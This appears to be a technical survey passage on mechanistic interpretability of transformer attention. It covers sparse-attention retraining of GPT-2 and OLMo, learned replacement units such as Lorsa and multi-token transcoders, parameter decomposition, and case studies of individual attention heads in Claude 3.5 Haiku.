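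The gates act after the softmax, so the remaining weights don't have to sum to 1 and a head can write nothing. This removes the usual reason for an attention sink. Attention to the start-of-text marker stays high through the later layers of the original GPT-2, but in the retrained model it drops sharply after layer 2 and is about zero from layer 5 onwards.

The gates also change what an attention score means. Adding the same amount to every score has no effect in an ordinary head, but in a gated head it opens more gates. A pair's own QK attribution can therefore largely explain whether the pair is connected, without a comparison with other positions. Other positions still matter, though, because a position with a closed gate counts in the softmax total and can lower the other weights even though the head copies nothing from it.

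Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss $L$ at or below a target $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta) \le \tau$$

In practice, Draye and colleagues minimize the number of open gates plus a penalty $\lambda (L - \tau)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\tau$ is its target, and they adjust $\lambda$ during training. When the loss is above the target, $\lambda$ rises and training puts more weight on prediction. Once the loss falls below the target, $\lambda$ decreases and training closes more gates. The pressure towards sparsity therefore grows until the loss rises above the target again, so the researchers don't have to choose its strength in advance.

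Keeping the $k$ highest-scoring positions for every query would be simpler, but even $k = 1$ would leave more pairs active than GPT-2 needed, and the rule would force every head to attend somewhere at every position.

### The cost of closing the gates

The experiments used GPT-2 Small and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
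| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Query-key pairs still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. A rise of 0.02 in the loss means the model typically gives the correct next token about 2 per cent less probability, and a rise of 0.04 means about 4 per cent less. On a 64-token text, an average head in the retrained GPT-2 has fewer than ten active pairs, so at most positions it copies nothing.

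Sparse attention may raise the loss somewhat more than the table shows, because the targets come from the original models, and an ordinary copy given the same extra training might have reached a lower loss. Draye and colleagues trained both kinds of copy in a preliminary experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and texts of up to 8,192 tokens. On two tests of finding a detail in a long text, the ordinary copy scored 0.918 and 0.925, and the sparse copy, with about 0.4 per cent of its pairs active, scored 0.919 and 0.922.

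Fewer connections also meant smaller circuits. To find the heads behind a behaviour, the researchers ranked them by activation patching, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the output of the rest. On a task that involved copying a string of letters, GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads to account for 90 per cent of its preference for the right letter, while the retrained model needed nine. On other tasks, including the indirect object task, the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections.

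### Blocking one component at a time

Draye and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2, to see which heads carry the links between features. To avoid listing every path through the heads, Kamath and colleagues had placed features at every layer. Draye and colleagues instead block one component at a time. They calculate the link once as usual and once with component $h$ blocked, with attention and normalisation fixed both times, and take the difference:

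$$c_h = A_{s \to t} - A_{s \to t}^{(h \text{ blocked})}$$

The component can be a whole head or one query-key pair within a head. The difference contains every path through the component, including paths that also pass through other components.

Because of this, the contributions can overlap. Suppose a link has a strength of 10, of which 6 passes through head A alone, 1 through head B alone, and 3 through A and then B. Blocking A removes 9 and blocking B removes 4, so the contributions add up to 13. The contributions are useful for ranking components, but unlike head loadings they don't divide a link into separate parts. The blocking also happens in the linear calculation rather than in the running model, so it can't show whether other heads would compensate for a missing one.

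Each component needs its own calculation, which is slow in an ordinary model. In the sparse model, pairs with a closed gate contribute exactly zero, so the researchers could skip nearly all of them. The time for one graph fell from several hours to several minutes.

They compared ten pruned graphs from four kinds of task. The sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to reach 90 per cent of the total contribution to a link. The reduction in heads is smaller because a head still counts if only one of its pairs matters.

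### The opposite of "large" in GPT-2

For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the sparse model's graph had 459 features before pruning and 82 afterwards. Most of the remaining features belong to four groups: features for opposition, mainly at the word "opposite"; features for size, mainly at "large"; features for text inside quotation marks; and the output "small" with a few features that predict it.

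Five heads account for 80 per cent of the links from the size features to "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. All five read from "large" and write at the final position, and they work in parallel rather than in a chain. Five heads are few enough to examine by hand and much easier to make sense of than forty.

The researchers then looked for the features that make these heads attend to "large". The queries depend mostly on the quotation features at the end of the prompt, and the keys depend on "opposite" and "large" features at the word "large". By this account, the model first moves the idea of "opposite" to the word "large", then moves the combined information to the end of the prompt, where the heads' OV circuits turn it into "small".

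Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with the findings in Haiku. The results broadly match, since in both models a few heads turn one size into another and "opposite" features help direct them. But those features were on the query side in Haiku, at the end of the prompt, while in GPT-2 they are on the key side. (One figure caption in the paper places the GPT-2 features on the query side, contradicting the text.) The two models may solve the problem differently, or the retraining may have moved the information elsewhere.

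The evidence is also weaker for GPT-2. In Haiku, suppressing the "opposite" features changed the answer. The GPT-2 account relies on attribution with attention held fixed, so it doesn't show that the heads would stop attending to "large" without those features. A direct test would suppress the "opposite" features in the keys of the five heads and check whether the heads stop attending to "large" and whether "small" becomes less likely.

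### Whether the sparse model explains the original

The retrained GPT-2 predicts text almost as well as the original but may work differently. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two versions on the indirect object task and on a task about choosing a later year, and found that they overlapped by about 40 to 50 per cent. They give no chance level, but two random sets of 30 heads out of 144 would share about 21 per cent. On ordinary text, the query-key pairs of matching heads overlapped by only 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads.

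They conclude that retraining reorganises the computation rather than just removing unimportant connections, and they regard this as an expected result, not a failure. But it limits what the sparse model can be used for. Its graphs would describe the system people use if a company deployed the sparse model itself, but the graphs only suggest hypotheses about the original GPT-2, which someone would have to test in that model.

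*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), takes the result as a sign that many attention patterns may be "redundant noise". Draye co-authored the survey, so this assessment isn't independent. The inference also goes beyond the evidence, because the retrained model, like Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial BiLSTMs, shows only that different attention can do the same job. After a week of retraining, GPT-2 can work with less than 1 per cent of its query-key pairs, but the original model may still rely on many of the others.

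Sparse attention may also move complexity elsewhere instead of removing it. If a head can copy from only a few positions, each vector it copies may have to carry more information, and the MLP layers may have to compute more. Counting heads and pairs per link wouldn't reveal this. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations of a model's behaviour. The feature-level results come from only ten graphs of one small model trained on short texts, because training a cross-layer transcoder for OLMo-7B would have cost too much.

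A related approach makes the weights sparse instead of the attention patterns. According to Barez and colleagues, models with fewer than 1 per cent of their weights active have much smaller circuits, but they perform worse than ordinary models and take far more computing power to train. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Retraining a finished model to make its attention sparse takes less computing power and has worked at 7 billion parameters. This retraining also adjusts the MLP layers' weights but doesn't make them sparse.

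### Making the dictionary's links sparse

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and train its SAEs so that their features have fewer links. Researchers usually train an SAE for each layer separately, so one layer's dictionary may have a single feature for plural nouns while the next has five narrower ones. The links between them then partly reflect how the dictionaries divide concepts into features, rather than what the model does.

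*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a benchmark for this problem. It ranks the links between two SAEs by their estimated strength, keeps the strongest $n$ and measures how far the model's output probabilities move from the original's. The absolute score is the area under the curve of this difference plotted against $n$. A low score means that a few links are enough to keep the output close to the original's. The relative score divides this area by the number of possible links.

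They also introduce Staircase SAEs, in which each layer's dictionary contains all the features of the earlier layers plus a set of new ones. A feature that persists through several layers, like the "panic" feature in GPT-2 Small, can then remain a single entry instead of being learned again at each layer. In their tests, 55 to 75 per cent of the features active at a given layer came from the sets added at earlier layers.

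The main experiments used a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Across whole transformer blocks, which include attention, Staircase SAEs had a relative score 63 per cent better than ordinary SAEs but an absolute score 29 per cent worse. The two results differ because the relative score adjusts for the number of possible links. In the last block, the absolute score, where lower is better, was 4.24 for the Staircase pair and 1.88 for the ordinary pair. But the Staircase pair has 20 times as many possible links, and dividing its score by 20 gives 0.21, which is 89 per cent better than 1.88.

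Fillingham and colleagues prefer the relative score for comparing designs, but acknowledge that adding inactive features can inflate it. The absolute score seems more relevant to someone who has to read the links, because it shows how well a given number of links reproduces the model's behaviour. Staircase SAEs improved the absolute score by 19 per cent across the MLP part of a block, but did not improve it across the whole block. In GPT-2 Small, the relative score improved by 39 per cent and the absolute score worsened by 23 per cent. That test covered only the MLP parts of three layers, on three prompts, so it provides no evidence about links through attention.

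The new Staircase features were no harder to understand than ordinary ones. In a blind comparison of 1,000 features of each kind from GPT-2 Small, people preferred the ordinary feature 348 times and the Staircase feature 342 times, and had no preference 310 times.

Jacobian SAEs, an earlier design, penalise links directly during training by adding up how strongly each later feature responds to each earlier one. They improved the score by 8.5 per cent overall but did worse than ordinary SAEs in the first and last layers. They also work only across MLP layers, because attention connects each position to many others. For GPT-2 Small, the full table of responses across one attention layer would need about 2.25 terabytes of memory.

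An early-stage experiment in 2025 went further and removed weak links. The researcher trained cross-layer transcoders and attention SAEs for Pythia-70M together with a mask that sets which earlier features each feature may depend on. The mask is the same for every text. In the version examined most closely, a typical feature kept about 100 links, and many of the features and links made sense. However, the researcher expected clear gains in interpretability only below about 20 links per feature. Reconstruction was poor, many features never became active, and the memory needed for the masks grows with the square of the dictionary size.

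Narrow features increased the number of links. A later feature that responds to animals in general might need separate links from "elephant", "lizard" and "cat" when a single "animal" feature would do. The experiment also took its attention patterns from the original model, so even a version with very few links would not explain why a head attends to one word rather than another.

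## Learned units in place of attention heads

Head loadings and QK attributions describe attention one head at a time, which makes sense only if a head is a natural unit of the model's computation. If several heads share one behaviour, a link with a single cause is split into many small head loadings, and no single head's QK attribution explains the link. Several groups have therefore tried to replace heads with learned units, much as SAE features replace neurons.

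### Attention superposition

Suppose that, at "like", head A gives a weight of 0.5 to "athlete" and 0.4 to "managers", while head B gives them 0.1 and 0.4. Neither head clearly picks out the subject of the sentence. But if the two heads' OV circuits are exact opposites, their contributions from "managers" cancel, and the layer copies from "athlete" with a net weight of 0.4. By combining heads in different ways, a layer might carry out more behaviours than it has heads. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with a model that represents more features than it has neurons.

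*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that attention heads often don't correspond to single functions. Some heads do several unrelated things. For example, heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" can also complete acronyms. Most heads in GPT-2 are hard to describe simply, and SAE features for attention outputs often draw on several heads. A toy model also fits five behaviours into two heads.

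This evidence is indirect. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can have several jobs without superposition. A head's output has many dimensions, so it can write the result of each job in a different direction, whereas a neuron writes in only one direction and later layers need other neurons to tell which of its meanings applies. A feature that draws on several heads isn't conclusive evidence of superposition either. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call such a computation distributed, and reserve "superposition" for a layer that spreads several computations across a smaller number of heads. Two heads that do the same job would be an example of distribution without superposition.

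*Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 update from Anthropic by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reported "significant evidence" of attention superposition. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, still suspected that it occurs but had no confirmed example in a real language model. They would count as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear from a few heads together. The heads that Haiku uses to break lines of text don't qualify, because each makes sense on its own. The 2025 and 2026 statements are compatible because the 2025 evidence comes from comparing how well different learned units imitate a whole layer, not from identifying a particular behaviour.

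### Multi-token transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues first trained a wide attention layer, with many simple heads, to imitate one layer of a model. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the results were messy and the training problems proved hard to fix. Their next design, the multi-token transcoder, doesn't have to learn attention patterns, because it mixes those of the original heads. Each feature $f$ works in three steps:

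1. An encoder reads the residual stream at every key position $j$ and computes an activation $u^f_j$.
2. The feature's own attention pattern, $P^f = \sum_h \lambda^f_h A^h$, moves these activations to the query position, which gives $z^f_i = \sum_{j \le i} P^f_{ij}\, u^f_j$.
3. A decoder multiplies $z^f_i$ by the feature's direction and adds the result to the output at the query position.

The mixing weights $\lambda^f_h$ come from training and are the same for every text. They can be negative, so a feature with a weight of 1 for head A and −1 for head B would pick out "athlete" in the example above. An extra pattern that always attends to the current position allows for features that don't move information between positions.

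Training minimises the squared error in predicting either the attention layer's output or the residual stream after the whole layer, plus a penalty on the activations. In an 18-layer model, Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features, many of which had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Features for induction relied mainly on known induction heads. Many others attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

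One test for attention superposition was to train a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error as the unrestricted one, and its features more often attended between seemingly unrelated words. Single heads are therefore poor substitutes for mixtures of heads. However, the restriction also penalises behaviours that two similar heads share, so the result is stronger evidence that behaviours are spread across heads than that they are in superposition in the narrower sense.

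Some behaviours may also span several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors of two layers together, and it needed roughly half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error. A transcoder for one layer can't represent a unit that spans several layers.

Another of their experiments tested SAE features as the source of a link. They interleaved the training of an ordinary SAE with that of a separate decoder, which moved each SAE feature through one head. The SAE features were harder to interpret than those of a single-head transcoder whose encoder was trained for this purpose, and they gave a similar or larger error except when very few features were active. An SAE may therefore divide a vector into different parts from the ones attention moves, although the test allowed only one head per feature.

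These comparisons are relative, so they don't show how much of a layer's output a multi-token transcoder misses. Kamath and colleagues gave up on using the design in attribution graphs when these errors built up from layer to layer. The transcoder also takes the original attention patterns as given, so it can't explain them.

Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain attention patterns separately by learning matched pairs of query-side and key-side features, with each feature responding to one direction. They struggled to reproduce the patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active pairs. Around 1,000 pairs, all for induction, accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many pairs they added. They suspected that each side of a pair needs more than one direction.

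### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, relearns the attention patterns instead. He and colleagues replace an attention layer with thousands of small heads, called units here to distinguish them from the original heads. Each unit has its own value vector $w_v$, which reads one number from each key position, and an output vector $w_o$, which sets the one direction it can write:

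$$z^u_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^u_{ij}\,(w^u_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{u \in \text{top } K} z^u_i\, w^u_o$$

At each position, only the $K$ units with the largest activations $z^u_i$ contribute to the output. The sum in the first formula shows how much each earlier word contributed to a unit's activation.

A unit's queries and keys have as many dimensions as those of an original head. Using fewer dimensions made the results much worse, which is consistent with Anthropic's difficulties with single-direction pairs. A separate QK circuit of this size for every unit would need too many parameters, so groups of units share one.

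| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |

He and colleagues trained Lorsa to reproduce the output of the original attention layer, using 800 million tokens per model. Lorsa left 11.3 per cent of the variance in the output unexplained when its QK circuits started from random values, 11.2 per cent when they started as copies of the originals, and 12.4 per cent when those copies were kept fixed. They conclude that Lorsa learns something that the original QK circuits don't contain. But letting the circuits change during training gains only about one percentage point, so units that attend exactly as one original head does can account for nearly as much of the output. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results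 for single-head transcoders, because a small gain in accuracy can require many more active features.

He and colleagues had a language model describe Lorsa units and SAE features from Pythia-160M, then predict their behaviour from the descriptions. Lorsa scored significantly higher in six of 24 comparisons and the SAE in three, with no clear difference in the other 15. The Lorsa units include narrower versions of many known attention heads, such as one that continues a number sequence and one that attends to the start-of-text marker.

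One unit handles induction for the word "you". It becomes active when the current word came before "you" earlier in the text, as "thank" does in "thank you". Its output comes almost equally from two original heads that both perform induction, which is good evidence that the behaviour is distributed across heads. But each head can be understood on its own, so the example wouldn't meet the standard that Luger and colleagues set for attention superposition.

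He and colleagues counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90 per cent of each unit in Pythia-160M. About half the units need only one head, a quarter need two, and the rest need three or more. Elsewhere they report that about 25 per cent of units span several heads, which matches the share that need at least three.

In Llama-3.1-8B, several units can also combine to carry one piece of information. For "36+62=", three units bring the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Another three units identify 62 in a similar way.

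Most Lorsa units are never active, which wastes much of the computation. Units that share a QK circuit often do related things, but some groups have no obvious connection, so it is unclear whether people can understand each unit independently. Lorsa's errors also tend to occur on the same tokens as the errors of SAEs trained on the same layer, and to point in similar directions. Replacing one with the other may therefore leave much of the same activity unexplained.

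### Complete replacement models

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team behind Lorsa, combined it with transcoders for the MLP layers to build a complete replacement model, with learned units for both the attention and MLP layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers attribution graphs of this type for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba. Neuronpedia's page for the model dates the release to April 2026, and the Lorsa dictionary is labeled as having about 16,000 units, with 64 active per token.

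In an ordinary attribution graph, the links include attention's effects without showing them separately. In a graph with Lorsa units, each active unit is a node, so a path can run from one transcoder feature through a Lorsa unit to another transcoder feature. A user can select a unit to see which earlier words contributed to it. The site also lists the query-side and key-side features that contributed most to the unit's attention, both individually and in pairs. Neuronpedia has used this method to redraw the graph for finding the capital of the state containing Dallas.

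These graphs make QK attribution available for an open model, but they show why the Lorsa unit attends where it does, not why the original heads do. Lorsa is trained only to match the heads' outputs, so a unit could attend to "Dallas" for a different reason from the heads it replaces and still write the right vector. Changing the listed features in the keys of the original heads would test this. Neuronpedia gives no figures for how closely the whole replacement reproduces Qwen3-1.7B's predictions, and errors could build up across its layers as they did with multi-token transcoders.

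### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, divide the model's weights instead of its activations. They trained a small language model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads each, then wrote each weight matrix as a sum:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $U_c V_c^\top$ is a subcomponent, which reads from one direction, $V_c$, and writes to one direction, $U_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns.

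There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. To find a useful one, the method uses a separate network to estimate how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a factor between its estimated importance and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 therefore stays unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount, even to zero. Training penalises any resulting change in the model's predictions, both for random factors and for factors that an optimiser chooses to maximise that change. Further penalties keep the number of important subcomponents low.

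The model has to tolerate every combination of these changes. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so both count as important. The decomposition had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 were important at any one position.

In an attention layer, the query matrices of the six heads are parts of one large matrix, and so are the key matrices. A query or key subcomponent can therefore write to several heads at once. Leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$, the attention score in head $h$ becomes

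$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,c'} (V_{Q,c} \cdot x_i)\left(U^{h\top}_{Q,c}\, R_{i-j}\, U^h_{K,c'}\right)(V_{K,c'} \cdot x_j)$$

This has the same form as a QK attribution, with subcomponents in place of SAE features. Layer 1 (the second layer) has only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, which gives 720 pairs. That is far fewer than the hundreds of millions for a typical SAE, although this model is also small.

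In head 1 of layer 1, about 60 per cent of the attention goes to the token just before the current one, and other heads in the layer also attend to it. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one pair of subcomponents, a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent, explains much of the attention to previous tokens. The query subcomponent is important at 96.7 per cent of tokens and the key subcomponent at 99.8 per cent. In several heads, the pair raises the attention score at short distances and has little or even a negative effect at longer ones.

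When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made almost no difference. The OV circuits of these heads appear to read mostly different parts of the residual stream, though the evidence is weak. The layer may therefore use one rule to attend to recent tokens and several heads to carry different information from them.

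An analysis with SAE features could easily miss this rule. The two subcomponents are active almost everywhere, so they act much like constants, and an SAE would probably represent them mainly in its bias. The effect would then appear in the part of the score that pairs the two biases, which varies with distance because of the rotary position embeddings.

A more selective pair connects verbs such as "is" and "seems" with an earlier "it". The query subcomponent is strongly active on most such verbs, but it is usually important only after words like "it" or "there", because otherwise it has nothing to match. A query-side feature can likewise be active without affecting where a head attends. The pair also sometimes wrongly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

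The model's loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the important ones, it was 2.94, which means the correct next token typically gets about a fifth less probability. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training. Varying the unimportant subcomponents at random gave a loss of 2.84.

Combinations of subcomponents chosen to be harmful did far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the difference between the original and altered predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after an optimiser had searched for the worst combination for 20 steps, and 25.3 after 160 steps. Many supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore matter a great deal in particular combinations.

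The methods differ most in how they treat the attention pattern:

| Method | Attention pattern | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoder | Mixes the original patterns | At equal error, needs a half to a quarter as many active features as a single-head version |
| Lorsa | Learns new patterns | Misses 11 to 12 per cent of the variance in one layer's output |
| Parameter decomposition | Keeps the original calculation and splits the scores | Raises the whole model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94 with only important subcomponents |

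The errors measure different things, so they don't provide a ranking.

### One direction per unit

Luger and colleagues criticise Lorsa, multi-token transcoders and SAEs on attention outputs for limiting each unit to writing in one direction. Such units can separate unrelated behaviours within one head and join contributions from several heads, but they also break up behaviours that need many directions.

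An induction head can copy almost any word because its OV circuit carries many dimensions at once. A Lorsa unit carries only one number from each position, so copying "you" and copying a surname require different units. He and colleagues list separate induction units for "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian text. A graph made of such units might show which word the model copied but not that all the copying follows one rule.

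Grouping the units afterwards might recover the rule. Multi-token transcoder features for induction often have nearly the same mixing weights, and Jermyn and colleagues grouped features by the similarity of these weights. They expected small groups for narrow behaviours and large ones for copying, but the group sizes varied smoothly, with no natural dividing line. Lorsa units could also be grouped by shared QK circuit, but some units that share one seem unrelated.

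Parameter decomposition also uses subcomponents with one direction, but it doesn't tie each attention pattern to one output. The same query-key pair can work with many value subcomponents, so the rule for attending doesn't have to be split up when the copied content varies. Bushnaq and colleagues also have a method for clustering subcomponents into larger parts, but it only considers subcomponents that are important at the same position. It may therefore miss the link between the query and key subcomponents of an induction head, which may never be important at the same position.

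Even the right unit might be hard to interpret, because all three designs that Luger and colleagues discuss have QK circuits with many dimensions. Explaining why a unit attends still means reading a long list of feature pairs. They suggest trying the methods on a few well-understood early heads to see whether the units match the known behaviours.

### Attribution graphs and the model's computation

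Bushnaq and colleagues object more generally that explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining the network's computation. A graph records how strongly one part of the network influenced another on a given input, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

For example, suppose two features each have an activation of 1, and a target equals either their sum or their product. If we measure each link as the activation times the gradient, both links equal 1 in either case, so the two graphs are identical. But removing one feature leaves the target at 1 if it is a sum and at 0 if it is a product.

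They say this objection also applies to their own graphs, which rely on gradients too. They add that gradients understate the effect of removing something when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one position. Splitting the weights therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself, but it gives researchers parts whose interactions they could study directly.

A further objection to transcoders and similar methods is that they replace part of the model with a different kind of network, which may reach the same output in another way. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have a separate unit for every training text and reproduce every output without revealing anything about the model. Requiring that unimportant parts can vary in any combination rules this out, because the extra units would interfere with one another. In tests with up to four times the original number of available subcomponents,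 the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of active transcoder features grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

Defenders of activation-based features answer that the requirement is useful only to the extent that the decomposition meets it, and 160 steps of optimisation were enough to break this one. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, since an optimiser can exploit tiny, irrelevant effects, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. Their method reconstructed the model with fewer active parts than transcoders did when each was trained in its usual way. It had no clear advantage when both had the same training objective, although the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training.

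Researchers can also test a graph by changing features in the original model, as Ameisen and colleagues did, and this would distinguish the sum from the product. QK attributions already provide much of the missing rule for attention, because they show how the features at two positions produce a head's attention score. The objection therefore applies more strongly to links with fixed attention, and to gradients through MLP layers, than to an analysis that includes the QK circuit.

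Researchers have also used activation-based features on much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, whereas the largest whole language model in the study by Bushnaq and colleagues has 67 million parameters. Many practical questions, such as which word a model copied, can also be answered without knowing its full algorithm. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts that researchers will combine tools, using parameter decomposition for attention and other methods for the residual stream and MLP layers.

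### Neurons as nodes

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that large models' neurons are already mostly readable. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* describes his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 90 per cent of these sides had one main function, and about 7 per cent had two related ones. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the audit used too loose a definition of a single meaning. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7 per cent of all neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and later about 70 per cent of a sample of 500. Better tools and a broader idea of what counts as one meaning could both have contributed to the increase.

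If the claim holds, neurons could replace many transcoder features as the nodes of a graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that in late layers, often around half of the active transcoder features closely match single neurons, and that the other features vary more between training runs. Transcoders were still much better at picking out specific two-word phrases. For links through attention, a neuron's output direction can serve as the source and its input direction as the target. But heads also read what earlier heads have written to the residual stream, and neurons provide no units for that.

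## Four attention heads studied across ordinary text

Kamath and colleagues named each attention head for what it did on one prompt, and they expected it to do other things in other contexts. Multiple-choice questions, for instance, make up very little of the text a model processes, so a description based on one of them may miss most of what a head does.

If earlier layers of GPT-2 Small already predict a word that has appeared in the text, head 10.7 attends to that word and makes it less likely. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) report this in *Copy Suppression*, after studying the head on a large body of web text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the head lowers the probability of "love", which leaves more for "war". In the indirect object task, it makes the correct name less likely because the name movers have already predicted that name. Someone who studied the head only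 on that task could wrongly conclude that it opposes correct answers in general. When the researchers removed everything except copy suppression from the head's direct output, the head kept 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions.

HeadVis, a tool that Luger and colleagues released in May 2026, makes this kind of study easier. It runs a model on many texts and records where each head attends. A user can pick a head, read texts on which it attends strongly or weakly, and request the QK attribution for any pair of words. To analyze the head's output, an OV attribution pairs features at the word the head reads from with features at the word it writes to. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 open models.

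Luger and colleagues used the tool on four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They chose these heads as case studies, so the results don't show how common each kind of head is.

### Matching by sound

HeadVis finds induction heads by their average attention weight on the token after an earlier copy of the current token. In Haiku, induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers also match similar words. One middle-layer head attends from "gleam" to the newline after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't appeared before.

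In the QK attribution for this match, the largest contribution pairs a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key-side feature for a newline after an "ee" sound. This matching is looser than in literal copying, but the OV attribution looks the same, with a "current token is a newline" feature at the attended position and a "say newline" feature at "gleam". The head copies the line break, so on this text it helps predict that the line ends after "gleam", not which word would rhyme.

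The same head also attends from the "'m" in "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm", which is ordinary induction. Other heads in Haiku match words across languages, words with opposite meanings, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". A score that counts only exact repeats misses all of these matches, but they follow the same procedure when described in terms of features.

### A head with three behaviours

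The second head, in an early layer of Haiku, helps the model measure line width by attending from each newline to the previous one. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes it in a study of how Haiku predicts where each line will end in prose wrapped to a fixed width, between 15 and 150 characters. To predict this, the model has to compare the length of the current line with the width of earlier ones.

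Luger and colleagues found that this head does two other things on ordinary text. Haiku's tokenizer splits the years from 1000 to 1999 into a "1" and a three-digit token, and the head attends from the three-digit token to the "1", as from "776" to "1" in 1776. It also attends between the pieces of long words, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours account for most of the examples they looked at.

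Different tokens can produce similar vectors, so the head might process all three kinds of token pair in the same way. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for pairs where its output was large, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The three kinds of pair formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. They treat this analysis as a source of hypotheses rather than a test, because the directions with the most variation aren't necessarily the ones that affect attention.

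These behaviours don't require superposition, because a head, unlike a neuron, can write in many directions. This head can add one vector when it joins "1" to "776" and a very different one when it processes a newline, so a later layer can extract the line width separately from the years using this head's output alone.

It is still unknown whether this head works alone. Luger and colleagues propose splitting it into three heads, one for each behaviour, and checking whether together they reproduce the original head's output.

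Splitting one head at a time might not be enough, though. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the head that mostly attends to the previous token also responds to punctuation, brackets and newlines. Both behaviours use the same query subcomponent, but it pairs with a different key subcomponent in each. The key subcomponent for punctuation is important at only 16 per cent of tokens. Both behaviours also span several heads, one of which attends to punctuation much further back. Splitting each head separately would therefore produce several fragments of the same behaviour.

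The years also show that a few examples establish little about a rule. Each QK attribution paired a "current token is 1" feature on the key side with a feature for the particular three-digit token on the query side, which suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. The attribution for 1776 describes the coupling for "776" and gives no information about "987", so reading a few more examples would probably not have revealed the limit. The researchers don't explain why the limit is at 1986.

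### From multiple choice to relevant content

The third head is one that Kamath and colleagues had traced in the question about the end of the Second World War, where it matched a "correct answer" feature on the right option. None of the texts where it attends most strongly is a multiple-choice question. Its attention patterns give only a vague idea of what it does, and its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

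The attributions were more informative, showing that the head also takes part when the model classifies the sentiment of a text and when it continues a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, a key-side feature marks some content as relevant, a query-side feature indicates that the model is about to produce content of that kind, and the OV circuit copies the marked content. The features differ completely between tasks. For example, the query-side feature for multiple choice is never active together with the key-side feature for sentiment.

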